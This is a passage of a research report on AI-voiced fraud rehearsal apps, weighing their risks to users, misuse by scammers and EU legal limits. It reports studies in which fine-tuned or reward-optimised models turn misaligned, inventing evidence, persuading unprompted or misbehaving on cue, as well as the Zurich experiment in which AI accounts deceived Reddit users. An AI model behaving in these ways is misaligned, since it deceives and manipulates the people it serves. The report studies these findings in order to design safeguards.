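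Most of the 25 employees Lain and colleagues interviewed for the 2024 paper also approved of the tests, but they had volunteered and worked at a company that had run such tests for years. After that study, the company revealed the experiment to all participants and offered to remove their data, and 14 people accepted. There is little evidence of lasting damage to trust. CREST, a British research centre on security threats, points out that critics had made some of their claims about trust and reporting without any direct test.

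Consent seems to affect how acceptable people find a campaign. In *What Makes Phishing Simulation Campaigns (Un)Acceptable?*, Schwab, Nussbaum and colleagues (2025) asked 793 people to judge imaginary campaigns. Participants found a campaign more acceptable if employees had agreed to it beforehand, and less acceptable if a click could lead to an interview with the employer or to dismissal.

### From the inbox to a practice call

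An AI rehearsal that users choose avoids the worst of this. If Maria has asked her app for a practice call, the caller's lies don't betray her, and no manager sees her score. She is also likely to pay more attention than a nurse who clicks on a link between seeing patients. The weak results from San Diego come from busy people who got a lesson they didn't ask for and left it within seconds, so they don't show that rehearsal fails.

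Practice could still embolden people who choose it. Maria can read out a code in a practice call and lose nothing, just as an employee can click and see only a cheerful web page. The explanation afterwards should describe what a real caller would have done with the code. People who resisted the call should get this explanation too, because many people who passed one phishing test failed another.

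Designers should also distrust the app's own progress charts. If two fixed emails can differ by 29 points, an AI caller that improvises will be much harder to resist on some days than on others, so a run of successes may mean only that the calls were easy.

Researchers also need to rule out the simpler explanation that phishing tests help because they work as reminders. A trial of rehearsal could include a group that receives only a short message every few weeks advising them to hang up and ring the bank.

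Lain and colleagues propose replacing surprise tests with drills, in which staff practise reporting openly labelled fake emails, much as they practise leaving a building in a fire drill. Rehearsing manipulation with a user's consent is a drill of this kind. It gives up the main advantage of phishing tests, which catch people off guard and so measure what they really do. Researchers could recover some of that advantage by asking volunteers to agree in advance to a single fake call, at an unannounced time some months after the training.

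## Can rehearsal teach manipulation or make it seem normal?

A user's consent makes it fairer to deceive her during a practice session, but it doesn't protect anyone else. People who rehearse manipulation could get better at it or come to see it as normal, and an AI trained to manipulate for practice might also do it elsewhere. There is little evidence about what users learn from rehearsal, and much more about how training to manipulate affects AI models.

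### When the user plays the manipulator

In *Bad News* and similar games, players learn propaganda techniques by using them. Newer games add AI. *Efficacy of Educational Misinformation Games* (2023) describes a game in which the player plays a propagandist who uses AI tools to make convincing falsehoods quickly. In *Cracking Aegis* (2025), players impersonate people and build emotional rapport to get secrets out of an AI character.

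Designers can reply that these tactics are already public, so a 15-minute game teaches a would-be propagandist very little. That is a fair answer for old tricks such as scapegoating. But the game makes the player a propagandist on the theory that people learn more from using a trick than from reading about it. If that is true, the extra learning could help them use the trick as well as recognise it.

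Existing studies mostly measure defence against manipulation. *How can we combat online misinformation?* (2022), an overview of the field, cites research in which games made players less willing to share misinformation. The 22 people who tried *Cracking Aegis* said afterwards that they meant to guard their personal information more carefully. Neither finding shows whether players became more willing or better able to deceive others, and no published trial appears to have tested how players treat a real person afterwards.

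The closest evidence comes from Capture the Narrative, a competition that Vassar, Masood and Pearce ran for 108 student teams from 18 Australian universities and describe in *On Capturing the Narrative* (2026). For four weeks, the teams tried to swing a presidential election in an invented country. Each could run up to 40 AI bots on a simulated social network, where 4,000 AI citizens read posts, changed their opinions and then voted. The bots produced about seven million posts, roughly 60 per cent of everything on the network. Teams scored points for changing opinions and for attracting likes and reposts. Seven participants said they gave up on subtle influence and turned to spam because it scored better.

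Before the competition, most of the 256 students surveyed agreed that they would feel guilt, shame and regret about spreading misinformation. Typical answers were 1 or 2 on a five-point scale, where 1 meant strong agreement. Among the 83 who answered again afterwards, typical answers were 3 or 4. Their stated willingness to help spread misinformation, for instance by building a bot for an employer, did not change significantly, and they were no more confident that they could spot bots.

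Vassar and colleagues suggest that a competition without real consequences can reduce the discomfort that keeps people from deceiving others. Their survey can't establish this, because it had no comparison group and two-thirds of the students did not answer the second time. Students may also have answered the later questions with the game in mind, where they had little reason to feel guilty because the citizens they lied to weren't real. A better test would measure how students felt about deceiving a particular real person, and compare them with students who had spent the four weeks defending the election. The competition had no defensive phase, and its organisers now recommend adding one.

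It did give students practical experience using knowledge that was already public. Three-quarters had never written code to post on a social network through its official interface, and afterwards half agreed that building a bot was easy.

Maria only receives practice calls, so she hears a fraudster's script, as any victim does, but doesn't practise delivering it.

### When manipulation looks normal

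Someone who never plays the manipulator could still conclude that manipulation is how people normally behave. The psychologist Robert Cialdini distinguishes descriptive norms, which are what most people do, from injunctive norms, which are what most people approve of. An anti-litter campaign that emphasizes how many people litter appeals to people's disapproval of littering, but it also shows them that littering is common.

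In *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990) put handbills on cars in a hospital garage and watched what 139 returning visitors did with them. The researchers found that 41 per cent threw the handbill on the ground when the floor had been covered with litter, compared with 11 per cent when it had been cleaned.

*Managing social norms for persuasive impact* (Cialdini, Demaine and colleagues, 2006) tested what happens when a sign describes other people's behaviour. The researchers placed marked pieces of fossilised wood along paths in Arizona's Petrified Forest National Park, where theft was a serious problem, and changed the sign at the entrance every two hours.

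| Message on the sign | Marked pieces stolen |
|---|---|
| Many past visitors have removed wood | 7.9% |
| The vast majority of past visitors have left the wood | 5.0% |
| Please leave the wood | 5.3% |
| Please don't remove the wood | 1.7% |

Every path in this experiment had a sign, so the first sign's message about widespread theft may have increased theft or may simply have failed to prevent it. People still often cite the experiment as proof that such messages increase theft. Visitors stole only 19 of 240 pieces under the first sign and 5 of 300 under the last. One visitor could have taken several pieces, yet the analysis treated each piece as a separate case.

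A study in Lagos supports the same conclusion. In *The curse of good intentions*, Cheeseman and Peiffer (2021) showed residents messages about corruption, then had them play a game in which they could bribe a referee. The messages mostly failed to discourage bribery. According to U4, an anti-corruption research centre, the game used real money and three of the five messages made people more likely to pay a bribe.

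The closest parallel to a rehearsal is a school programme in which pupils role-played refusing classmates who kept urging them to drink. Cialdini and colleagues, citing *Resistance-skills training and onset of alcohol use* (Donaldson, Graham and colleagues, 1995), report that the pupils came away believing drinking was more common among their peers than they had thought. This shows that practising a refusal can make the pressure, and the behaviour behind it, seem widespread, though it doesn't show that the pupils drank more.

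Users are more likely to copy giving in to fraud than committing it. Few people will take up fraud because an app told them it is common. But suppose Maria reads out her code in a practice call and the app consoles her by saying that most people do. This is kind and may be true, but it presents handing over the code as the normal response. The app could instead say that banks never ask for the code and, if true, that most people who get this call hang up.

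The mix of calls may matter too. In another experiment by Cialdini and colleagues, 18 per cent of people littered on a clean path, 10 per cent on a path with one handbill on it, and about 40 per cent on a path with eight or more. The drop from 18 to 10 per cent could be due to chance, but the researchers had predicted it, reasoning that one piece of litter draws attention to how clean the rest of the path is. An app in which every caller is a fraudster resembles the heavily littered path. One fraudulent call among several honest ones might instead remind Maria that most callers aren't fraudsters.

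Users may also get used to being pushed by an assistant they otherwise trust. If the assistant that plans Maria's meals also plays a fraudster every week, she may stop noticing when it presses her to buy something. She could instead become more wary, since people in the study by Smith and colleagues trusted AI assistants less after one had manipulated them. It is unclear which effect would be stronger over months of practice. A trial could have the everyday assistant make a pushy recommendation some weeks into the programme, and compare the responses of users whose fraudster had the assistant's name and voice with those of users whose fraudster had a different name and voice.

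### When training changes the AI

A prompt, such as an instruction to play a fraudster, affects only the conversation it is in. Fine-tuning, which trains a model further on new examples, changes how the model behaves in every later conversation. The three trials of AI rehearsal used prompts.

Instructions can still weaken a model's safeguards while they are in the prompt. In *Beware of Your Po!* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a small model refused 91 per cent of harmful requests, but only 63 per cent when unsafe guidelines were added to its prompt. Deleting the guidelines undoes this effect, but the effects of fine-tuning remain. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned the same model to play 95 different characters, average refusals on another test fell from 98 to 75 per cent, with larger drops for more villainous characters.

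Designers may be tempted to fine-tune because a model trained to be helpful and harmless can be bad at playing villains. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) found that models often replaced a character's scheming with crude aggression, which would be of little use to Maria in rehearsing for fraud.

The danger is that training a model to do one harmful thing can make it behave harmfully in other ways. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure computer code without telling the user. When asked questions unrelated to code, the models praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

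A designer could label scam dialogues as educational, but this may not stop a model trained on them from misbehaving elsewhere. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), one of the original results was that the bad behaviour did not spread when the training examples presented the insecure code as educational, which seems to favour rehearsal. But Dubiński and colleagues retested this and found that a model trained on the educational examples did misbehave when a question contained cues from its training. Diluting the harmful examples had a similar result. A model trained on one part insecure code to four parts ordinary helpful chat gave bad answers less than 0.4 per cent of the time on standard questions, but 22 per cent of the time when told to format its answers like code. A rehearsal model could therefore pass a general safety test and still misbehave when a customer's question resembles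 the scam dialogues, for example by mentioning her bank.

AI researchers have borrowed the word inoculation for one remedy. In *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025), the training prompts openly ask for the bad behaviour, which makes the model less likely to show it when nobody asks. But Dubiński and colleagues found that wording similar to the training prompt could bring the behaviour back, even when that wording meant the opposite. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports the same weakness in a related method, and adds that such cues have this effect only in a model that has been through the fine-tuning.

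Chang, Ho and colleagues (2025) studied persuasion directly in *Emergent Persuasion*. They fine-tuned a small model on truthful arguments about harmless subjects. The model then argued for conspiracy theories in 59 per cent of test conversations, up from 23 per cent, without being told to persuade. Even an AI trained as an honest debating partner might start trying to persuade people when nobody has asked it to.

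Rewarding an AI for winning is riskier still. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, had small models play a prosecutor in historical trials and rewarded them only for convincing an AI juror. Against a stubborn juror, the models went from inventing about one piece of evidence per case to more than six. They also invented more when selling a house or giving nutrition advice, tasks they had not been trained on. Honest logical argument was also associated with success, but the reward did not favour it over lying. The best results came from telling the models which methods were acceptable, showing them some examples that used only those methods, and penalising any others. A practice caller rewarded for fooling users would have the same incentive to lie, especially to users who had learned to resist.

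Three papers suggest limits to this spread. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced it but found that it depended heavily on superficial features of the training data. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that it was predictable, and strongest for questions close to the training examples. That is only partly reassuring here, because conversations about money and trust are close to a scam dialogue. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, produced the effect with AI-written questions and answers, but not reliably with human-written documents that had the same content. Scam dialogues for a rehearsal would probably look more like the AI-written questions and answers.

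A model fine-tuned to play fraudsters may never harm anyone in this way if it does nothing else. The risk arises when the same model drops the role and explains how to stay safe, because Maria has to trust that advice completely. Prompted rehearsals carry a smaller risk of the same kind if the company later trains its general assistant on the recorded sessions. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) found that harmful examples were enough to produce dishonesty even when they made up just 1 per cent of the training data.

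### Could scammers reuse a simulator?

Criminals could use a convincing simulated fraudster to defraud real people. For common scams, however, they hardly need one built for rehearsal, because most widely available models may already play the part. In *I Do Intend to Deliver*, Squire (2026) gave ten such models a plain description of a simple online sales scam, and eight of them played the seller in almost every conversation. The buyer paid in advance in 737 of 1,200 conversations, but the buyers were AI models playing customers who wanted the goods, so this figure is weak evidence of how often people would pay.

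Squire published the prompts, partly because consumer-protection agencies already describe the scam. The same argument applies to a rehearsal app that uses well-known frauds and an ordinary model. It is much weaker for a simulator whose designers have removed a model's safeguards or improved its tactics through thousands of sessions with real users. Records of which users gave in to which tactics would be more useful to a criminal than the script.

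### Which designs carry which risk

| Possible harm | Design in which it is most likely | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Users become readier to manipulate | A competition that scores users on how many people they influence, with no turn at defending | One before-and-after survey |
| Giving in looks normal | An app in which every call is a fraud and the feedback stresses how many people fall for it | Experiments on litter, theft and bribery, and one school programme |
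| Users stop noticing pressure | Frequent practice with the assistant they use every day | None either way |
| The AI manipulates outside the exercise | A model fine-tuned on scam dialogue, or rewarded for fooling users, that also gives advice | Many experiments on AI models, none on a rehearsal system |
| Criminals reuse the simulator | An openly released system that its designers have tuned to beat real people | Indirect, from AI buyers |

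## What harm can a rehearsal do to the person taking part?

After a practice call, Maria could go on believing something the caller told her, or start to distrust her real bank. She might also overestimate her new skill or feel shaken. The app would have a record of which tactics work on her. Researchers have mainly tested AI rehearsal for its benefits, so most of the evidence on these harms comes from other settings.

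| Possible harm | Evidence from trials of AI rehearsal | Evidence from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| False claims stick | Average certainty of a true belief did not fall straight after a debate with Szabó and colleagues' chatbot | Experiments on debriefing and corrected misinformation |
| Distrust of honest people | Some of Deng and colleagues' helpers took an innocent AI character for a fraudster | Experiments on fact-checks, media literacy tips and warnings |
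| Overconfidence | Deng and colleagues found no significant effect on confidence | Experiments with invented test scores, and surveys of staff after phishing tests |
| Distress | A few remarks in interviews | Laboratory studies of threatened self-esteem and exclusion |
| A record of weak points | None | Interviews with people who worked in scam compounds |

### False claims that outlast the explanation

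People often keep a belief after learning that somebody invented the evidence for it, which psychologists call belief perseverance. In *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975) gave students false scores on the unfamiliar task of distinguishing real suicide notes from fake ones, then explained that they had assigned the scores at random. Students told they had done well still thought they were better at the task than those told they had done badly, and people who had watched the whole session made the same mistake about them. A fuller explanation, which also described how such impressions survive, generally corrected the students' views of themselves.

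*Perseverance of Social Theories* (Anderson, Lepper and Ross, 1980) found the same with beliefs about the world. Students read about one successful and one unsuccessful firefighter. In some versions the successful one took risks, and in others he was cautious. The students wrote down why this might be so, and most then learned that the cases were fictitious. Afterwards, they estimated how often good and bad firefighters choose the risky option. Among students who had learned the truth, those who had read about a successful risk-taker estimated that good firefighters choose it 36 percentage points more often than bad ones, while the others estimated 1 point less often. These two groups were 37 points apart, compared with 66 points among students who never learned the truth, so learning it removed less than half of the difference.

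Anderson and colleagues suspect that writing an explanation helped the belief survive, because the explanation still seemed plausible after the evidence was discredited. The same could happen in a practice call. If Maria thinks of a plausible reason for a bank to need the code on her screen, she may still remember it after the app has exposed the caller.

Research on news reports has found a similar effect, called the continued influence effect. *The continued influence effect and situation models* describes a typical experiment, in which a report blames the closure of a waterworks on a company's toxic waste and later withdraws the accusation. Readers still hold the company responsible. The evidence is more mixed for accusations that affect only how people see someone's character, and *Did he or didn't he?* suggests that a withdrawn claim may keep influencing people only when it fits the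 rest of the story. Fraudsters' claims usually do fit together, since the stolen card explains the call and the call explains the request for the code.

How much remains depends heavily on what the explanation covers. Greenspan and Loftus (2021), in *What happens after debriefing?*, showed 439 students a video of a theft and used leading questions to plant two false details in some students' memories, one about the stolen item and one about the colour of a woman's jacket. Students then got no explanation, a typical one, or a fuller one that named the false detail about the stolen item but not the one about the jacket. The table shows how many of those who had accepted each false detail still accepted it about a week later.

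| False detail | No explanation | Typical explanation | Fuller explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen item (named in the fuller explanation) | 76% | 65% | 18% |
| Jacket (not named) | 77% | 78% | 74% |

Telling students that the questions had contained false information hardly helped, but telling them which detail was false removed most of its effect. An app that only tells Maria "the caller was lying" may therefore leave her believing most of the lies.

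A warning beforehand does not solve the problem either. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) warned people that a particular video was fake, then showed it to them. The AI-altered video showed a local official admitting to a bribe. In two experiments, 53 and 47 per cent still judged the official guilty because of the video, compared with 12 and 10 per cent when background noise hid the confession. Even among viewers who accepted that the video was fake, about half relied on it. However, the official was fictional, and the researchers can't rule out that some viewers judged him as they would a character in a film.

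Maria is unlikely to keep believing that someone spent £640 on her card, because she can check her account and knows that the app made the story up. She is more likely to keep believing general claims that the caller slipped in, for example that banks move customers' money to a "safe account" during an investigation.

Careful corrections do seem to work. Greene and Murphy (2023), in *Debriefing works*, followed up 1,547 people a week after showing them fake stories about COVID-19 and correcting the stories in detail. Participants believed the stories less than they had at first, and the stories' small effects on their health plans had disappeared. The researchers corrected everyone because they did not want to leave anybody misinformed during a pandemic. The study therefore had no uncorrected group for comparison, and forgetting may explain part of the improvement.

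Clayton, Porter and colleagues (2024), in *Improving debriefing practices for participants in social science experiments*, found that standard debriefs often failed for political misinformation. Misinformation about vaccines raised hesitancy by 14.3 percentage points without a debrief and by 8.4 points with a standard one. A prompt, detailed correction worked much better when people also had to tick a box affirming that they had seen false content. This combination improved the accuracy of their beliefs by more than two points on a seven-point scale, though some may have ticked the box and given the expected answers without permanently changing their minds.

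Standard debriefs worked more consistently for harmless myths, such as the idea that toilets flush in opposite directions in the two hemispheres. Few people have strong loyalties about how banks handle fraud, so a practice scam is probably easier to correct than practice propaganda. In Szabó and colleagues' trial, certainty fell only after participants had also read an essay full of misinformation.

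### Doubting what is true

The critics of *Bad News* showed that training can lower belief in true messages along with false ones. Hoes, Aitken and colleagues found the same problem with more familiar methods in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (2024). They studied 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Some saw two mock Facebook posts containing fact-checks, media literacy tips or news coverage of misinformation, while others saw no such posts. Everyone then rated the accuracy of true and false claims from 1 to 4.

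In the United States, four of the six versions tested increased doubt about true claims by 0.10 to 0.13 points, and five reduced belief in false claims by 0.14 to 0.37 points. In Poland, four versions increased doubt about true claims by 0.13 to 0.16 points, but only the two fact-checks reduced belief in false ones. None of the effects in Hong Kong was statistically significant, possibly because the participants there were younger.

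These effects were small, and both the extra doubt and the benefit had disappeared when the researchers contacted the American participants a week later. The posts mostly didn't change people's trust in journalists, scientists and other institutions. Hoes and colleagues still consider the extra doubt worrying, because people see far more true news than false news.

Later studies differ on how general the problem is. *A Health Media Literacy Intervention Increases Skepticism of Both Inaccurate and Accurate Cancer News* found that a health-focused lesson made people more suspicious of accurate reports, and recommends adding tips on what to trust. But Simchon and colleagues found no general rise in disbelief across 33 inoculation experiments. The content of the lesson may matter more than whether it comes before or after the falsehood.

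Vague warnings seem especially likely to cause undue doubt. Clark and Lewandowsky also showed some people a genuine video of the official's confession. On a scale from −3 to 3, viewers rated his guilt at 2.18 without a warning and at 1.49 after a general reminder that deepfakes exist. Warned viewers were no more likely to call the video fake, so the reminder made people discount genuine evidence without helping them spot fakes. The researchers advise against using such warnings at all, and "Any caller could be a fraudster" is a warning of the same kind.

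A rehearsal might cause more distrust than two Facebook posts, since the user has a whole conversation with someone who is lying to her. In the study by Smith and colleagues, people who saw labels exposing an AI's manipulation rated that AI as less ethical, reliable and well-intentioned than people who saw no labels. The AI deserved this distrust, but after a practice call the user could come to distrust honest callers too. But Maria knows who is lying and why, and she can direct her suspicion at unexpected callers. Nobody appears to have measured which effect is stronger by testing how people respond to honest callers after an AI rehearsal.

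Such a test matters most for older people, whom many fraud programmes are meant to help. Among the Americans in the study by Hoes and colleagues, older participants were less likely to believe false claims and more likely to doubt true ones. If the same is true of phone calls, training that adds suspicion would make older people doubt genuine calls even more often.

### More confidence than skill

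Training can make someone better at resisting fraud and still leave her worse off if it makes her take more risks. Suppose that ten fraudsters ring Maria in a year. Before training, she hangs up on eight of them and listens to the other two, with a 50 per cent chance of resisting each, so on average she is defrauded once. Training raises her chance of resisting to 70 per cent, but she now feels confident enough to listen to five of the callers, so on average she is defrauded 1.5 times.

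These numbers are invented. No published trial appears to have tested whether AI rehearsal raises confidence more than skill. The older adults in Deng and colleagues' trial did not become significantly more confident. The worry comes instead from other settings, such as the phishing lessons that made some employees feel safe.

The experiment by Ross and colleagues shows how an easy practice call could mislead someone. The students understood that their scores meant nothing, but the scores still affected how well they expected to do next time. Anderson and colleagues mention similar results for people's views of their own persuasiveness and logical reasoning. If Maria defeats a weak caller, learning that he was weak may not fully correct her opinion of herself. Someone who loses to an unusually good caller could make the opposite mistake and conclude that she can't handle phone calls safely.

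People may also start out overconfident. Clark and Lewandowsky cite research in which people overrated their ability to tell deepfakes from real videos. A rehearsal that the user loses might correct this. In Sagarin and colleagues' experiments, seeing their own mistakes seems to have corrected the overconfidence of students who judged advertisements.

A protected session could also teach people that talking to fraudsters is safe. In the app, staying on the line carries no risk, and the call ends with an explanation and perhaps some praise. Someone who gets used to staying on out of curiosity, as one of Yuan and colleagues' students did, might treat a real fraudster as another chance to practise. To find out, researchers would need to measure how long people stay on a suspicious call after training and whether they give anything away.

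### Distress

A person who gives in during a practice call learns something unwelcome about herself, which research ethicists call inflicted insight. The best-known case is Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments in the 1960s, in which volunteers discovered that they would give a stranger what they believed were dangerous electric shocks because an experimenter told them to. In a later survey, 84 per cent of the former participants who replied said they were glad to have taken part, though that doesn't prove the experiments did them no harm.

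Explaining a deception doesn't always end the distress it caused. In a dissertation on debriefing, Miketta found that people whose self-esteem an experiment had threatened still felt the effects a day or more later. Others played a virtual ball game in which the other players appeared to exclude them, and their mood suffered for several hours, even after an improved debrief. These laboratory participants had no warning, so a call that Maria has asked for should hurt less. But *Unringing the bell* points out that people can feel foolish or betrayed when they learn that researchers have deceived them, and a user deceived without warning could feel the same about an app.

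These studies are a poor guide to how more vulnerable people would react.

**Former victims** have good reason to want practice, but the call may make them relive a traumatic experience. Gressel and colleagues interviewed survivors of scam compounds and a few victims of romance scams, recruited through charities, survivor networks and a support group. They accepted only people they had confirmed were physically safe and mentally stable. An app that anyone can download makes no such checks. Practice might help some victims regain a sense of control, but no trial seems to have shown this.

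Lonely users are most at risk from rehearsals of romance fraud, because the AI has to win their affection before it can show how a fraudster would exploit that affection. Knowing that the character is simulated may not stop a lonely person from missing it. Participants in the week-long experiment by Gressel and colleagues believed the AI was human, so the experiment can't show how attached people become to an announced simulation or how they feel when it ends.

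**Children** may find it harder to let go of a false story. Greenspan and Loftus cite an experiment that led primary school children to remember choking on a sweet or being abducted by a UFO. Nearly 40 per cent still strongly endorsed the false memory after a debrief. In another study they cite, which used a childhood balloon ride that never happened, only one participant still believed in and remembered the ride after a debrief. The two studies used different stories and procedures, so age may not explain all of the difference. An AI playing a fraudster for practice also has no need to invent events in a child's past.

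**People prone to delusions** may take a practice caller's claim that the police are investigating them, or that someone is watching their account, as confirmation of their fears. Telling them afterwards that the call was practice may not calm them. Greenspan and Loftus note that people who have just learned that an experimenter deceived them may suspect that the debrief is another trick. Smith and colleagues cite work linking AI use to psychosis and self-harm, but that work concerns other kinds of conversation, and nobody knows how often a practice call would cause such a reaction.

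### A record of each user's weak points

An app that adapts its rehearsals to a user has to record what works on her. After a few sessions, Maria's data might show that she resists flattery, gives in to deadlines after about four minutes, and worries most about her savings.

Criminals already work hard to collect such information. Workers from scam compounds told Gressel and colleagues how they gathered each target's "key information" in the first few conversations, including job, family, hobbies, daily schedule and experience with investments. The scammers then dropped people who seemed to have little money and looked for signs that the others were open to manipulation, such as loneliness. Some workers had also received training based on a personality test. A leaked rehearsal record would give criminals much of this information at once, and it would also show how the person behaved under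 pressure, which they can't learn by asking questions.

A record of which exercises a user failed might not make a fraudster's attack much more persuasive, since tailoring arguments to the individual added very little in Hackenburg and colleagues' political experiments. Fraudsters would gain more from knowing whom to call. In a made-up example, 5 per cent of people on an ordinary list give in to a false deadline, compared with 50 per cent on a list of users who failed an exercise on false deadlines. A gang with the second list could find the same number of victims with a tenth of the calls. Failing an exercise may predict real losses much less well than this example assumes.

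The company that runs the app could misuse the record too. It could use the same deadlines that worked on Maria in her practice calls to sell her things. If her bank provides the app and she asks for a refund after a real fraud, the bank might argue that, given her training, she should have known better.

There seems to be no published study of what rehearsal systems store or who can see it, but research projects do produce detailed records. Smith and colleagues sorted 1,927 messages from people facing a manipulative AI into 16 kinds of response, and offer the dataset as one of their contributions. The dataset is valuable for designing better protection, and data that doesn't identify anyone can't be used to pick out victims. But a practice app has to link its record to a particular person to choose her next call. Nobody has shown that people learn more from calls fitted to their weaknesses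 than from ordinary ones, so the benefit of keeping such a record is unknown.

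## What safeguards would a rehearsal system need?

Designers can prevent some of these harms and make others less likely. Some precautions are based on experiments, some on law or research ethics, and a few on little more than common sense. The user's consent comes first, because a rehearsal without it is manipulation.

### The Reddit experiment

Researchers at the University of Zurich caused a scandal in 2025 by experimenting on people without their consent. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they had AI-run accounts argue with people on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and invite others to change it. The accounts posted 1,783 comments and earned 137 of the marks that users award when someone has changed or seriously challenged their view, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. Some accounts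 used invented personal histories. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* lists a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

The forum's users had asked for arguments, but not for an experiment or invented testimony. The researchers replied that they had checked every comment for harm before posting it, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rule against AI comments. They also apologised, as Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports. The bioethicist Samia Hurst argues for consent in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), on the grounds that study participants are providing a service, so researchers must tell them about the risks, even low ones.

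An ethics committee that had seen the plan called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to inform participants as much as possible and follow Reddit's rules, according to Swissinfo. But the committee's decisions were not legally binding, the university told 404 Media (*Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*). The university stood by its approval and gave the principal investigator a warning, and the researchers decided not to publish. Independent reviewers of a rehearsal system would therefore need the power to stop it.

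The researchers also falsely told the AI in its instructions that the Reddit users had given informed consent and agreed to donate their data, iAfrica reports. A model usually can't check such a statement, so relying on the model to refuse is a poor safeguard against a dishonest operator.

### Warning people without spoiling the exercise

The American Psychological Association's ethics code allows psychologists to deceive research participants only if the study's likely value justifies it and no honest method would work. They may never deceive people about anything likely to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. They must explain the deception as early as they can, preferably as soon as the person finishes taking part, and let the person withdraw their data.

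US federal rules on human research exempt brief, harmless behavioural experiments on adults from most requirements. If an experiment involves deception, the exemption applies only when participants have agreed beforehand to be misled. This lets people consent to deception without knowing what form it will take. The rules cover researchers, not companies that sell an app, but an app can ask its users for the same consent.

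But a user who expects a fraudster is on her guard. Forewarned people can still be influenced, as Clark and Lewandowsky's viewers were, but she doesn't have to work out whether the caller is honest, as a real target would.

Mixing honest and fraudulent calls restores the need to tell them apart. The app can tell Maria that an AI will voice every caller in the next ten minutes, that only some callers will be honest, and that she will find out afterwards which ones were. It withholds only what she is practising to judge, which is whether each caller is honest. No published trial appears to have compared this arrangement with a fully announced attack.

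### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act bans some AI manipulation outright. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, as the German regulator notes in the Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*. It covers a system only if all four of these conditions hold:

1. Somebody sells the AI system, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
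3. The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

A practice fraudster clearly meets the first two conditions and may meet the third. Whether the ban applies usually depends on the fourth. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* list security training that imitates phishing as an example of a system outside the ban. Such training may exploit people's mental biases without their knowledge, provided that the effect is temporary, the purpose is beneficial and nobody suffers significant harm.

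This helps rehearsal designers, but it makes legality depend on a fact few of them have measured. The guidelines are also not binding. The European Commission adds that harm that is minor for most people may be significant for children, older people or people with disabilities, and it advises caution where the risk is uncertain. A separate ban covers AI that exploits weaknesses due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. Loneliness doesn't count as such a weakness, but exploiting it can still fall under the general ban. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

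Consent helps but does not guarantee that a rehearsal system is allowed. The Commission accepts that a language course using subliminal techniques isn't manipulative if it is open about them and the learner freely agrees. But the ban also covers techniques that people can't resist even if they notice them.

Since 2 August 2026, a second duty has required providers to design AI systems so that people know when they are dealing with one, according to the European Commission's page on the rules. In its guidelines, the European Commission (2026) accepts a single clear notice before the first interaction in most cases, but expects reminders in riskier ones, such as systems that talk to older people or give financial advice. For voice systems, it suggests a spoken statement at the start and further reminders in longer conversations, particularly when the AI changes role. A special tone or a line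 in the terms and conditions is not enough by itself.

Providers can skip the notice if everyone likely to encounter the system would find it obvious that it is an AI, as with a computer-controlled character in a single-player game. The provider of a fraud simulator that has a lifelike human voice and is open to the general public would be unwise to rely on this exception.

During a practice call, Maria may ask the caller, "Are you a real person?" A real fraudster would say yes, but the Commission wants providers to ensure that an AI discloses what it is whenever someone asks. The safest design has the app answer truthfully in a different voice and then let the caller continue. This sacrifices little realism, because Maria already knew that an AI was speaking and still doesn't know whether this caller is honest.

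Researchers have more freedom than companies because the AI Act excludes systems built and used solely for scientific research, although ethics rules and data protection law still apply. With their university's approval, Deng and colleagues did not tell participants that the study used AI until the interview at the end. An EU research team could probably do the same, but a company selling the same system could not. The Act also excludes product testing before release, but not tests in real-world conditions.

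### What AI developers allow

Designers who build on another company's model also have to follow that company's rules. Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, published a constitution for its models in January 2026. Its honesty rules apply to sincere statements, so playing a role a user requested doesn't count as lying. But Claude should not exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass people's reasoning, and a business that builds on Claude may not use it against the business's own users, for instance by creating false urgency.

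OpenAI takes a similar position in its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. By default, a model should not mislead the user, but a user can ask for a role-play in which it does. A model also must not steer users towards its own agenda, whether by psychological manipulation or by hiding relevant facts.

So both companies give great weight to what the user herself has set up. False urgency from a practice caller is acceptable only if Maria asked for the exercise and it serves her interests. In most apps, though, the operator writes the fraudster's instructions, and the model has no direct evidence that Maria agreed to anything. If she requests the exercise in the conversation, that provides some direct evidence of consent, but it is weak because a dishonest operator could invent her request, much as the Zurich team invented consent.

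### The safeguards and their support

The table lists ten safeguards, the main reason for each, and how well the evidence supports it.

| Safeguard | Main reason | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Informed choice | Research ethics rules and the Zurich case | Firm as a rule, with little evidence on how it affects learning |
| A weak and fictional attack | False claims can outlast the explanation | Fair for fiction, but nobody has compared weak and strong practice attacks |
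| A visible change of role | The European Commission's advice on reminders | A recommendation, with no direct trial |
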